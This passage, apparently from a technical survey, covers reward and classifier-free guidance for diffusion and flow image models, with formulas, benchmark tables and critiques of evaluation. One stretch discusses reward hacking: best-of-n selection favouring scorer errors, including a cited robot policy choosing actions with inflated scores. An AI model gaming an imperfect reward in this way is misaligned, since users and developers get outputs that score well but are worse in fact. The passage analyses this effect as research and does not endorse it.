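The plug-in result follows because a step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump. The gradient is therefore zero at every particle, so the guided sampler behaves exactly like the unguided one, which is symmetric. Best-of-n fails only if all n samples land on the negative side. In a simulation with modes at −5 and +5, Dandapanthula and Boffi found success rates of 50.2% for one sample, 74.0% for the best of two, 93.1% for four and 99.6% for eight, in line with the formula.

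The theorem's result for plug-in guidance depends on the jump in the reward. For a smooth reward, the one-particle gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the expected reward, which reflects the chance of ending in the better mode. Replacing the step with a steep ramp would therefore restore some guidance, but nearly all of it would come from rare endpoints that land on the ramp between the modes, and a sampler with a few particles would hardly ever draw one. With a smooth bump as the reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi found that plug-in guidance favoured the positive mode on its own, and that best-of-n strengthened the preference.

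Best-of-n also isn't designed to match the tilted probability. For R = 2, the correct probability of the better mode is 88%. Best-of-3 happens to match this, but best-of-8 gives 99.6%. For large R, n has to be about 1.44·R to match. The equal split between the modes also favours best-of-n. If only one sample in a thousand came from the better mode, best-of-8 would find that mode less than 1% of the time.

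A second test used a two-dimensional checkerboard with 18 filled squares and a reward that peaked near its centre. Dandapanthula and Boffi drew exact samples from the reward-tilted distribution by rejection. The total variance was 0.46 for exact samples, 1.93 for plug-in guidance with one particle and 1.40 with eight. The guided samples were too spread out because many stayed in squares far from the reward's peak, whereas plug-in guidance makes a single Gaussian cluster too narrow. Combining best-of-n with reward damping brought the samples much closer to the exact distribution.

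They also applied best-of-n to the FLUX.1 pictures of a diner with an "ECLIPSE" sign. The average probability that the vision-language model saw a clear sign was:

| Guidance | One image | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One particle | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Eight particles | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| One particle, damped | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

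The better of two unguided images scored higher than a single image made with damped guidance. It took only slightly longer, since an unguided image takes 7 to 15 seconds and a guided one 11 to 23. When the best of 16 images was selected, the choice of guidance made almost no difference. But the same model selected and scored the images, so the scores had to rise with the number of candidates. Each row also comes from a pool of only 20 images.

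### Steepest Guidance

Guidance can respond to a step in the reward if it estimates the gradient from the probabilities of endpoints instead of from the reward's slope. Takakura and colleagues use this idea in Steepest Guidance, which they introduced in September 2026. It rests on an identity from reinforcement learning known as REINFORCE. For any function f of the endpoint,

∇E[f(x₁) | xₜ] = E[f(x₁)·∇log p(x₁ | xₜ)]

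On the straight path, ∇log p(x₁ | xₜ) = t·(x₁ − x̂₁)/(1 − t)². A sampler can therefore draw a few endpoints, multiply each one's difference from the predicted endpoint by its score, and average the results, without differentiating the reward or the model.

Exact guidance follows the gradient of V, which is one expectation divided by another:

∇V = E[exp(r(x₁))·∇log p(x₁ | xₜ)] / E[exp(r(x₁))]

Using the same few endpoints for the numerator and denominator gives an estimate that is wrong on average. With one endpoint, exp(r) cancels and leaves ∇log p(x₁ | xₜ), which averages to zero and so gives no guidance. Takakura and colleagues replace V with the expected reward E[r(x₁) | xₜ], which has no denominator. If the endpoints come from the right distribution, the estimate is correct on average, however many are used.

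In the two-number example, take the point 0.2 at t = 0.5 with a reward of 2 for −1 and 0 for +1. The average guidance from each estimator is:

| Endpoints drawn | REINFORCE estimate of the exact guidance | Steepest Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.71 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −1.71 |
| 4 | −1.24 | −1.71 |
| Unlimited | −1.83 | −1.71 |

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. Takakura and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting from each endpoint's reward the average reward of the other endpoints, which leaves the expected result unchanged.

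Steepest Guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. Like the gradient at the predicted endpoint, its push keeps growing in proportion to the reward, while the push that would sample the tilted distribution exactly levels off. The method greedily chooses, at each moment, the push that maximizes the improvement in expected final reward minus a penalty for the size of the push. Takakura and colleagues prove that the exact version of Steepest Guidance never lowers the average reward. They also prove that it doesn't lower the reward minus the KL penalty if its strength is at most twice that of the matching tilt.

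The test used two modes at −3 and +3 with a step reward of 10. Estimating the exact guidance from a few endpoints sometimes steered samples to the wrong mode. Steepest Guidance steered them to the right mode but gave them the wrong distribution. The regularised version came close to the correct distribution.

For images, Takakura and colleagues compared Steepest Guidance with SVDD and with DOIT, which uses REINFORCE to estimate the exact guidance. They drew four endpoints per guided step on FLUX.1 and averaged over 32 images of a golden-yellow lion:

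| Reward | Unguided | DOIT | SVDD | Steepest Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.66 |
| PickScore | 21.45 | 22.10 | 22.42 | 22.62 |
| Compressibility | −8.26 | −7.61 | −6.59 | −4.68 |
| Blueness | −0.33 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.13 |

Across three prompts, four rewards and two models, Steepest Guidance had the highest average in 22 of 24 comparisons. SVDD was slightly ahead in the other two, both for PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Making DOIT's guidance up to 12 times stronger didn't close the gap on ImageReward.

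These results show that the method is good at raising a reward, but they provide little evidence about fidelity, because the images were scored with the same reward that steered them. Takakura and colleagues also tuned the guidance strength separately for every prompt and reward, and didn't compare the method with plain best-of-n. In practice, the estimates weren't truly unbiased, because the endpoints came from a fast approximate sampler on FLUX.1 and from one-step predictions on Stable Diffusion.

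### Selecting on several rewards

Selection uses only each sample's total score, not gradients, so opposed gradients can't cancel. In the earlier example of two rewards that share a peak at 10, gradients pushed samples towards a false equilibrium at 0, where there are no data. The model's three possible outputs, −1, +1 and 10, have total rewards of 1.41, 1.41 and 2. If they are equally common, best-of-4 returns 10 in 80% of runs and never returns 0. The total can also be a function that is awkward to differentiate, such as the smaller of two scores.

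Particle weights can also correct guidance that adds separate fields. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend the weighting rules of Skreta and colleagues to almost any combination of several diffusion models, together with a reward. For example, the target might favour samples that are likely under one model and unlikely under another. The particles can follow any reasonable velocity, and the weights correct for the mismatch with the target. This correction becomes exact as the number of particles grows. To compute the weights, the sampler has to track every model's probability density along paths that the model wouldn't have generated. Mattar and Freedman have tested this only on Gaussians and small images of handwritten digits, so its compute requirements and accuracy on large image models are unknown.

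Selection fails when none of the particles satisfies all the rewards. Suppose each requirement holds for one sample in ten, independently of the others:

| Requirements | Samples that meet all of them | Chance that best-of-8 finds one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 57% | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 8% | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 2,995 |

Samples that score well on every reward are even rarer when the rewards conflict. Best-of-n then returns the sample with the highest total reward, which may score very well on one reward and poorly on the rest.

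SMC can sometimes avoid the steep rise in computation by meeting the requirements in stages. If a portrait's hair takes shape before its expression, the sampler can first select particles with curly hair and later select sad faces among their copies. But it copies each particle whole, so it can't combine the hair from one with the expression from another. If an early round drops every particle that could have satisfied both rewards, later rounds can recover only as far as the remaining noise lets the image change.

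## Classifier-free guidance: matching the prompt against looking real

Even without an added reward, text-to-image models usually steer their samples with classifier-free guidance (CFG), which strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans introduced CFG in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) to replace an earlier method that needed a separate classifier for noisy images.

CFG gets two velocities from one network. During training, developers leave out the prompt for 10–20% of the examples, so the network learns a velocity v_cond for images that fit a prompt and a velocity v_uncond for images in general. Each sampling step then runs the network twice, with and without the prompt, and combines the results:

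v = v_uncond + w·(v_cond − v_uncond)

At w = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it uses only the conditional velocity. Above 1 it extrapolates past the conditional velocity. Text-to-image experiments often use values between 3 and 15. Users can replace the empty prompt with a "negative prompt" that describes something to avoid.

### The prompt as a reward

By Bayes' rule, the images that fit a prompt have the distribution p(x)·p(prompt | x), up to a constant. This is the tilted distribution for the reward r(x) = log p(prompt | x). Its value function is

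V(xₜ, t) = log E[p(prompt | x₁) | xₜ] = log p(prompt | xₜ)

Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, derive the matching result for the velocities:

v_cond − v_uncond = ((1 − t)/t)·∇log p(prompt | xₜ)

The right-hand side is the exact guidance field for this reward. With a perfect network and w = 1, CFG therefore samples the tilted distribution exactly. Other rewards need an average over many endpoints at every step, but here the network has already learned that average from training on captioned images.

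The weight w is meant to multiply the reward, which would give the distribution p(x)·p(prompt | x)ʷ. The exact value function for that target is log E[p(prompt | x₁)ʷ | xₜ], but CFG uses w·log E[p(prompt | x₁) | xₜ]. The average of a power generally differs from the power of the average, so the two functions have different gradients. At w = 2, CFG adds the exact fields of two identical rewards, which causes the same kind of error as adding the exact fields of two different rewards.

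### What the sampler produces when w is above 1

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, work out an example in which everything is Gaussian. Images in general are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 2, and images that fit the prompt have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the samples is:

| w | Intended distribution | CFG with fresh noise (SDE) | CFG without (ODE) |
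|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The ODE column follows from how the velocity acts on Gaussian data. If the data has variance s, the velocity rescales the starting noise until its variance is s. Mixing the velocities for variances 1 and 2 with weights w and 1 − w multiplies powers of the two variances, giving 1ʷ × 2¹⁻ʷ. Tilting instead takes a weighted sum of the inverse variances, w/1 + (1 − w)/2, which gives a variance of 2/(w + 1).

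Most of the excess guidance comes early. The reward in this example is −x²/4 plus a constant, so the formula for quadratic rewards applies. If s² is the variance of the endpoints that xₜ can still reach, exact guidance has the denominator 1 + w·s²/2, while CFG always uses the denominator for w = 1, 1 + s²/2. Near t = 0, where s² = 2, CFG guidance is (w + 1)/2 times as strong as exact guidance, which is 2 times for w = 3 and 4.25 times for w = 7.5. This ratio falls to 1 as the endpoint becomes certain.

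Bradley and Nakkiran also show that, in the limit of small steps, each step of the SDE version combines an ordinary denoising step for the prompt with a small random step towards a sharpened version of the noisy distribution. This sharpened version raises the prompt term to the power 2w − 1.

With several clusters, CFG also changes which of them appear. Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, place ten equally common points on a circle and use a condition that fits four neighbouring points twice as well as the other six. Tilting keeps those four equally common at any w. At w = 9, however, CFG produced the rarest of the four only a tenth as often as the most common, and the two outer points nearly disappeared. Their formula for the ODE version explains why. On the straight path, the density of the samples is proportional to

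p(x)·p(prompt | x)ʷ·exp(−w(w − 1)·∫ ((1 − t)/t)·‖∇log p(prompt | xₜ)‖² dt)

where the integral follows the path that led to x. The last factor lowers the density of samples whose paths crossed regions where the prompt's push was strong.

A related effect appears within a single cluster. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) studies two classes that don't overlap. Every member of the chosen class fits the condition perfectly, so tilting gives the same distribution for every w of at least 1. The paper proves that strong CFG still crowds the samples into the edge of the chosen class that is farthest from the other class. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) limits this result to the outlying classes when there are many classes in a high-dimensional space.

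On the way to that edge, samples can move outside the data and back. In the two-number example, suppose the data are at −1 and +1 and the prompt fits only +1. At the point 0.2 when t = 0.5, the predicted endpoint is 0.38 without the prompt and 1 with it. At w = 3, CFG steers towards 0.38 + 3 × 0.62 = 2.24, well beyond any data. With a perfect network, the sample still ends at +1, because the extra push disappears as the two predictions converge. But Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any nonzero level of network error, there are cases where a large enough w leaves the final samples outside the data.

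### Why people use it anyway

With a perfect network, w = 1 would give the right images. In practice, images generated at w = 1 are often incoherent and follow the prompt poorly. A larger w helps, but researchers disagree about why. One explanation, from Karras and colleagues in 2024, is that a network with limited capacity spreads its samples too widely, especially without a prompt. Moving away from the less accurate prediction, the one made without the prompt, would then move samples towards realistic images.

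*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a solvable model that assumes the unconditional network is cruder than the conditional one. The model represents images that fit the prompt by several Gaussian clusters and the unconditional network by a single Gaussian, which has the same spread as an individual cluster and a centre equally far from all the clusters. In this model, CFG multiplies each cluster's distance from that centre by w, which exaggerates distinctive features, and concentrates samples around the image that the sampler would make from all-zero noise.

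They tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts whose images split almost evenly at w = 1, for example between a subject facing left and one facing right. As w rose, more images matched the version that came from nearly structureless noise. The other version became rarer but did not vanish, which is consistent with a limit that Pfrommer and colleagues derive on the collapse.

### The measured trade-off

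FID, the usual measure of realism, relies on an image-recognition network that turns each picture into a list of features. It fits one Gaussian to the features of real pictures, with mean m₁ and covariance S₁, and another to those of generated pictures, with m₂ and S₂:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2·(S₁S₂)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means the Gaussians match. A set of flawless but nearly identical pictures scores badly, because its covariance is too small. FID also tends to fall as the number of pictures grows, so scores computed from different numbers of pictures aren't comparable.

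Peng and Ma measured the effect of w on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model, with 5,000 captions and 10 sampling steps. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that have a generated image nearby in feature space.

| w | CLIP (prompt match) | ImageReward | FID | Colour saturation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.317 | 0.65 | 26.9 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.319 | 0.71 | 29.2 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
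| 7 | 0.315 | 0.43 | 31.4 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.305 | −0.03 | 40.8 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

As w rises from 3 to 5, the prompt match improves slightly while FID and variety get worse. Above 5, the prompt match declines too, so there is no longer a trade-off. The recovery in recall at w = 9 probably doesn't reflect a real increase in variety. Jiang and Ma found that another diversity score also rose under strong guidance, and they attribute this to artefacts that make bad images differ from one another.

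Sampling in few steps makes strong guidance look worse than it is. When Jiang and Ma ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 at w = 23, an extreme setting, increasing the number of steps from 8 to 32 improved FID from 82 to 73 and ImageReward from −0.33 to 0.29. Saturation fell only from 0.47 to 0.45, still above the 0.33 of real photographs. Much of the damage to image quality therefore came from numerical error, while the guidance itself caused the oversaturation.

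For images of a given class, the best FID comes at a much lower w. Peng and Ma generated 50,000 ImageNet images with SiT-XL/2 in 50 steps. FID worsened from 2.39 at w = 1.5 to 6.52 at w = 2.5, and recall fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, rose from 0.80 to 0.89. In the earliest guidance experiments, in 2021 and 2022, FID was also best at low strengths, while a score for the quality of individual images kept rising as guidance got stronger. People who judge one picture at a time therefore tend to choose a higher w than the one that gives the best FID.

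### Guiding only in the middle

CFG is most excessive early in sampling, when noise is high, so one remedy is to turn it off there. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) turn CFG off (w = 1) outside a middle range of noise levels. In a one-dimensional example with two modes, CFG at w = 6 lost one mode almost entirely, and turning it off at high noise restored that mode. Turning it off at low noise made little difference to the result but saved network evaluations.

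On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, the change improved the FID of the large model EDM2-XXL from 1.81 to 1.40. The best setting used CFG in 6 of 32 steps, at w = 2.0 instead of 1.2. Matched by noise-to-signal ratio, the interval runs from about t = 0.38 to t = 0.84 on the straight path. The FID of the diffusion transformer DiT-XL/2 improved from 3.04 to 2.40.

Restricting CFG to an interval works less well with strong guidance and few steps. Jiang and Ma applied CFG only in the middle 60% of sampling and raised w there to keep the total guidance constant. With 8 steps, this slightly improved FID on three Stable Diffusion models at a nominal w of 3, but worsened it at w = 7 and above. On SDXL at w = 7, FID rose from 72.9 to 79.5. More steps narrowed the gap. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 32 steps and w = 23, the interval version had a slightly worse FID (75.4 against 72.8) but produced more varied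 and less saturated images.

Jiang and Ma's own schedule, DG-CFG, also concentrates guidance in the middle, but raises and lowers it gradually. On SDXL, the highest ImageReward across guidance strengths was 0.42 for DG-CFG and 0.21 for constant guidance, and FID at those strengths was nearly the same.

CFG++, which Chung and colleagues introduced for diffusion models, changes the schedule less obviously. A sampling step can be split into predicting the clean image and adding back the right amount of predicted noise. Ordinary CFG uses the guided prediction for both parts, while CFG++ uses it for the clean image and takes the noise from the unconditional prediction. On the straight path, a step of size h with CFG++ strength λ moves the sample exactly as far as ordinary CFG with

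w = λ·(t + h)·(1 − t)/h

With 50 steps and λ = 0.5, the equivalent w is 0.5 at the first step, 6.5 halfway through and 0.5 at the last step. So CFG++ also guides mainly in the middle. Chung and colleagues instead justify CFG++ as a way to keep samples on the data manifold.

### Limiting the predicted image

Other remedies keep w constant but restrict how guidance changes the predicted endpoint. CFG adds (w − 1)·Δ to the conditional prediction of the endpoint, where Δ is the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) splits Δ into a part parallel to the conditional prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the parallel part scales the whole image, like turning up the contrast. For example, if the conditional prediction is (4, 0) and Δ is (1, 1), CFG at w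 = 5 gives (8, 4). Without the parallel part, it gives (4, 4).

Sadat and colleagues' method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), shrinks or removes the parallel part of Δ, limits the length of Δ, and subtracts some of the guidance from earlier steps. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 at w = 10, APG improved FID from 27.5 to 22.2 and recall from 0.41 to 0.49. On SDXL at w = 15, FID improved only from 26.3 to 25.4. Saturation fell from 0.28 to 0.18, which they count as an improvement, but lower saturation isn't always better because real photographs are fairly saturated.

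Peng and Ma keep the direction of Δ and cap the result. Their method, PMC-CFG, uses the largest w up to the chosen value that keeps the guided endpoint's length within a fixed multiple of the conditional endpoint's, such as 1.05. Comparing methods at the same w is misleading here, because APG and PMC-CFG weaken the guidance. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each method's best ImageReward was:

| Method | Best w tested | ImageReward | CLIP | FID | Saturation |
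|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 5 | 0.71 | 0.319 | 29.2 | 0.41 |
| APG | 9 | 0.81 | 0.317 | 25.9 | 0.23 |
| PMC-CFG | 9 | 0.83 | 0.318 | 25.6 | 0.23 |

APG and PMC-CFG had better FID and ImageReward than CFG at its best, but very slightly lower CLIP scores. Neither adds network evaluations. Both might improve further at guidance strengths above 9, the highest tested.

*CACFG* (Collins, Vice and colleagues, 2026) sets an absolute limit on the length of latents. Many image models use latents that encoder training keeps close to a standard Gaussian, so the length of a realistic latent has a predictable upper bound. The paper estimates that 95% of latents should fall within this bound, but at w = 7.5, 40% of CFG's sampling paths exceeded it. The method keeps the predicted endpoint within a bound that changes over time.

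Flow models have their own variants of classifier-free guidance. CFG-Zero* multiplies the unconditional velocity by a fitted factor before extrapolating, and skips the first few steps. Rectified-CFG++ first moves the sample with the conditional velocity, then corrects it with guidance computed at the new position. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) moves each noisy point towards places where the conditional and unconditional predictions agree.

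### Guidance by a weaker model

The unconditional prediction can also be replaced altogether. Autoguidance, from Karras and colleagues, uses a weaker version of the same model:

v = v_weak + w·(v_strong − v_weak)

Both models can receive the prompt, so the difference between them reflects quality more than prompt matching. The method also works without a prompt, but it needs a weaker model that makes the same mistakes as the stronger one, only larger.

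Autoguidance doesn't remove the scaling error. If the strong model's samples have variance 1 and the weak model's have variance 2, the ODE again gives a variance of 2¹⁻ʷ. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports oversaturated images once w exceeds about 2. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the length of Δ, and a projection similar to APG's raised the usable w to 2.5–3.

Developers can also build guidance into training. Models trained with the method in *Perceptual Flow Matching for Few-Step Generative Modeling* (2026) produce satisfactory images without CFG, which saves the second network evaluation.

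### Adding a reward

When someone steers a text-to-image model with a reward as well, the sampler has two guidance fields:

v = v_uncond + w·(v_cond − v_uncond) + g

At w = 1, the first two terms reduce to the conditional velocity. Adding the exact g for the reward, computed from endpoints that fit the prompt, then gives the correct tilted distribution. When w is above 1, the result is no longer that distribution, even if g is exact.

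In the Gaussian example, suppose the reward is r(x) = x, so higher numbers are better, and g is exact for the conditional model. At w = 1, the reward moves the average sample from 0 to 1. For samples above 0, the prompt guidance pushes back towards 0, and raising w strengthens that push. Solving the ODE gives an average of 0.67 at w = 3 and 0.47 at w = 5. The average should fall somewhat, because a stronger prompt term should reduce the reward's influence, but the intended distributions have averages of 0.50 and 0.33. The samples therefore move too far towards the reward. They also vary too little, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.50 at w = 3. Anyone who changes w also has to retune the strength of the reward.

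Guidance may also become far too strong when the reward and the prompt agree. A reward that scores how well an image matches its text pushes the sample in much the same direction as CFG, so their effects add up. A method that checks for opposed gradients would not detect this problem, because the angle between the two directions is small.

CFG can also make the reward model's scores unreliable. Most reward guidance scores the predicted endpoint, and if the sampler computes that endpoint from the guided velocity, the endpoint is extrapolated too. In the two-number example, the reward would be evaluated at 2.24, although the data stop at 1. With images, the reward model would score an oversaturated picture unlike those in its training data. Computing the endpoint from v_cond avoids this and gives 1 in the example, but it doesn't account for where the stronger prompt guidance is moving the sample.

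## Steering images with text and preference rewards

Classifier-free guidance relies on what the image model learned about prompts. A separate scoring network can add other information, such as which of two pictures people prefer or whether a picture contains three cats. Researchers use the same few networks to steer images and to judge the results, which affects how far the published scores can be trusted.

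### Scorers for text and preference

The most common measure of text alignment is the CLIP score. CLIP turns the image and the text into two vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Images that fit their text often score around 0.3, and some papers multiply the score by 100. Because CLIP encodes the image and the text separately, it can miss fine mismatches between them.

BLIP-ITM (image-text matching) processes the image and the text together and estimates the probability that they match. VQAScore turns the prompt into a question for a vision-language model and uses the probability that the model answers yes as its score, much like the reward for the neon sign in the FLUX.1 damping test. Yu and colleagues use both as stricter checks on CLIP.

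Preference scorers learn from people's choices between images. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image a score s and predicts that image A will beat image B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

If A scores one point higher than B, A should win 73% of the votes. The odds that A wins are exp(s(A) − s(B)), which is also the factor by which tilting changes the ratio of A to B. If people prefer A three times out of four, tilting by s triples the ratio of A to B. Samplers often multiply the score before tilting, and a multiplier of 10 turns odds of 3 to 1 into a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

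The three preference scorers that appear most often in steering experiments have different training data:

| Scorer | Built on | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | About 500,000 choices between pairs of images on a public website |
| ImageReward | BLIP | About 137,000 expert rankings, covering prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | A large set of preferences, reflecting fidelity, prompt match and visual appeal |

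The details for PickScore and ImageReward come from *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which adds that ImageReward emphasizes the prompt more than PickScore does. The description of HPSv2's judgements comes from *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025). The scorers use different scales, so a gain of 0.02 on HPSv2 may matter as much as a gain of 0.5 on ImageReward.

An image that scores well on a preference reward may still leave out part of the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that its preference reward doesn't explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt. The developers therefore add one score for requested content, another for unwanted additions, and a penalty for reward hacking they have already observed.

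GenEval uses object detectors to check prompts more literally, but it can also be wrong. *EPIC* (2026) describes GenEval as largely saturated and reports an audit of 227 images that GenEval had marked as failures, 190 of which GPT-5.5 judged correct. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many of GenEval's passes are wrong, but it suggests caution about small differences in GenEval scores between methods.

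### Measures of fidelity

In photo editing, fidelity means keeping whatever the edit shouldn't change. LPIPS runs the original and edited images through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart their internal features are, with zero meaning no difference. Identity similarity usually compares the features a face-recognition network extracts from the original and edited portraits, and a higher value means the person is easier to recognise.

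CLIP-IQA measures the quality of a single image without comparing it to the original. It checks whether CLIP places the image closer to a phrase like "good photo" or to one like "bad photo". Blur and artefacts should lower the score, but replacing the sitter with a different person doesn't necessarily lower it. CLIP-IQA also isn't an independent measure when CLIP supplies the reward.

When there is no original image to compare against, researchers can measure how close generated images are to real ones. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) does this with features from DINOv2, a network that learns from images without captions. It draws a sphere around each real image in this feature space, reaching to that image's fifth-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Held-out real photographs scored only 0.87, so a perfect generator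 shouldn't be expected to score 1.

### Why the steering score can't certify the result

Suppose an image's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point. Picking the highest-scoring of eight images raises the score by 2.0 points on average but true quality by only 1.0, because it also favours images with large positive errors.

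A second scorer can reveal the gap if its errors differ from those of the steering score. In this example, a scorer with equally large but independent errors would measure the correct gain of 1.0. If its errors had a correlation of 0.8 with those of the steering score, it would measure 1.8. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP-IQA all build on CLIP, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of a real gain than agreement between unrelated scorers.

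In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as a robot chose among more candidate actions, it increasingly picked ones whose predicted scores were too high.

In the example above, true quality rises less than the score, but in other cases it can fall. If the scorer's errors have longer tails than the differences in quality, choosing from more and more candidates eventually selects mostly for error, and quality drops back towards the average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect reward too strongly must make the results worse. Gradient guidance carries an extra risk because it can create errors that none of the model's own samples contain.

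Many image scorers share some errors. *Guidance Matters* (2026) shows that HPSv2 scores often increase with the strength of classifier-free guidance, which also makes colours more saturated. To separate the effect of saturation from that of guidance, the paper varied the saturation of 20 real photographs. In most cases, more saturation raised the score. The newer HPSv3 also gave higher scores to images made with stronger guidance. Varying the colours during the scorer's training may help. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* did this for its preference reward by randomly changing the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images.

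Other errors concern the contents of the picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that popular scorers for aesthetics, preference and text alignment all fail to penalise structural artefacts. The finding comes from fine-tuning image models, but the same scorers would not steer a sampler away from these artefacts either.

### Editing faces with two prompts

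Yu and colleagues tested several methods on 1,000 randomly chosen portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs. A flow model of faces served as the frozen model. Each edit combined "sad" with "angry", "happy" or "curly hair", and the reward was the CLIP score for the prompts. The results below are averages over the three pairs:

| Method | CLIP | BLIP-ITM | VQAScore | Identity | LPIPS (lower is better) | CLIP-IQA | Seconds per image |
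|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGrad | 0.274 | 0.326 | 0.596 | 0.677 | 0.203 | 0.495 | 124.5 |
| GLASS-FKS | 0.253 | 0.082 | 0.311 | 0.329 | 0.313 | 0.586 | 635.2 |
| Plain gradient guidance (cov-G) | 0.290 | 0.525 | 0.751 | 0.543 | 0.217 | 0.535 | 11.1 |
| PCGrad | 0.276 | 0.444 | 0.578 | 0.602 | 0.219 | 0.535 | 13.5 |
| Conflict-aware guidance | 0.291 | 0.597 | 0.755 | 0.681 | 0.226 | 0.543 | 11.3, after 20.4 minutes of training |

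FlowGrad optimises through the whole sampling run, and GLASS-FKS selects among particles moved by GLASS Flows. PCGrad removes the parts of the two gradients that oppose each other. Conflict-aware guidance adds the two gradients and blends the sum with the gradient of a learned value network.

The CLIP scores of plain and conflict-aware guidance differ by only 0.001, which is less than the variation between runs, and their VQAScores are also too close to tell apart. Conflict-aware guidance scores somewhat better on BLIP-ITM and much better on identity, at 0.681 against 0.543, so the sitter is easier to recognise. Its LPIPS is slightly worse because the picture as a whole has changed a little more.

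FlowGrad nearly ties with conflict-aware guidance on identity and has the best LPIPS, but it follows the prompts less well. This may be partly because it makes smaller edits. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would score perfectly on identity and LPIPS, so neither measure is very informative without a text score. FlowGrad's edits were also uneven, with a VQAScore of 0.768 for "sad" and 0.424 for the second prompt.

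PCGrad, which is meant to stop one reward from overriding another, was more uneven still, at 0.785 and 0.371, whereas simply adding the gradients gave 0.748 and 0.753. For two gradients of equal length, PCGrad only lengthens their sum, so the imbalance probably comes from gradients of different lengths or from a detail of the implementation. PCGrad's BLIP-ITM results also contain an error, since the scores for the two prompts, 0.650 and 0.337, average 0.494 rather than the printed 0.444.

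GLASS-FKS had the highest CLIP-IQA score for image quality, 0.586, although Yu and colleagues write in the paper's text that conflict-aware guidance was highest, with 0.543. The GLASS-FKS portraits preserved the sitter poorly and rarely matched the prompts. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the method's high variance with a limited number of particles.

That explanation is incomplete, because the stated reward contains only CLIP scores and no term for resemblance to the original photograph. Exact samples from the tilted distribution would therefore show many different people. Editing methods usually preserve the person's likeness by starting from the noise that the unguided ODE would turn back into the photograph. GLASS Flows add fresh noise during sampling, which weakens the link between the starting noise and the photograph. More particles should improve the match to the prompts, but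 they wouldn't restore the likeness unless the reward also scored resemblance.

Yu and colleagues suggest that GLASS-FKS did better in its original tests because those tests used a stronger image model and a richer combination of rewards. The image model is the more likely reason, since Holderrieth and colleagues tested their four rewards separately.

Conflict-aware guidance is almost as fast per image as plain guidance, but only for large batches, because it also requires 20.4 minutes of training. Spread over 1,000 images, the training adds 1.2 seconds to each. A single portrait takes over 20 minutes in total, about ten times as long as with FlowGrad. If every prompt pair needs its own training run, conflict-aware guidance is faster overall than GLASS-FKS for two or more images per pair, and faster than FlowGrad for eleven or more. All times are for one RTX A5000 graphics card.

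Yu and colleagues also show each method at only one setting, although they say plain guidance is very sensitive to its strength. Trying several strengths would show how much identity plain guidance could recover by giving up a little text alignment. The averages also combine easily reconciled prompts with "sad" and "happy", which may be harder to reconcile. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the CLIP reward can produce adversarial artefacts and that this makes the value network harder to train.

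### Reward guidance on FLUX

Holderrieth and colleagues tested gradient guidance on the much larger image model FLUX and used GenEval as a separate check. They scored the decoded predicted endpoint but didn't differentiate through the generative model, because the full gradient didn't fit in 80 GB of memory. They also reduced the image size and applied guidance only between t = 0.2 and t = 0.7. Each row below is a separate experiment with one reward:

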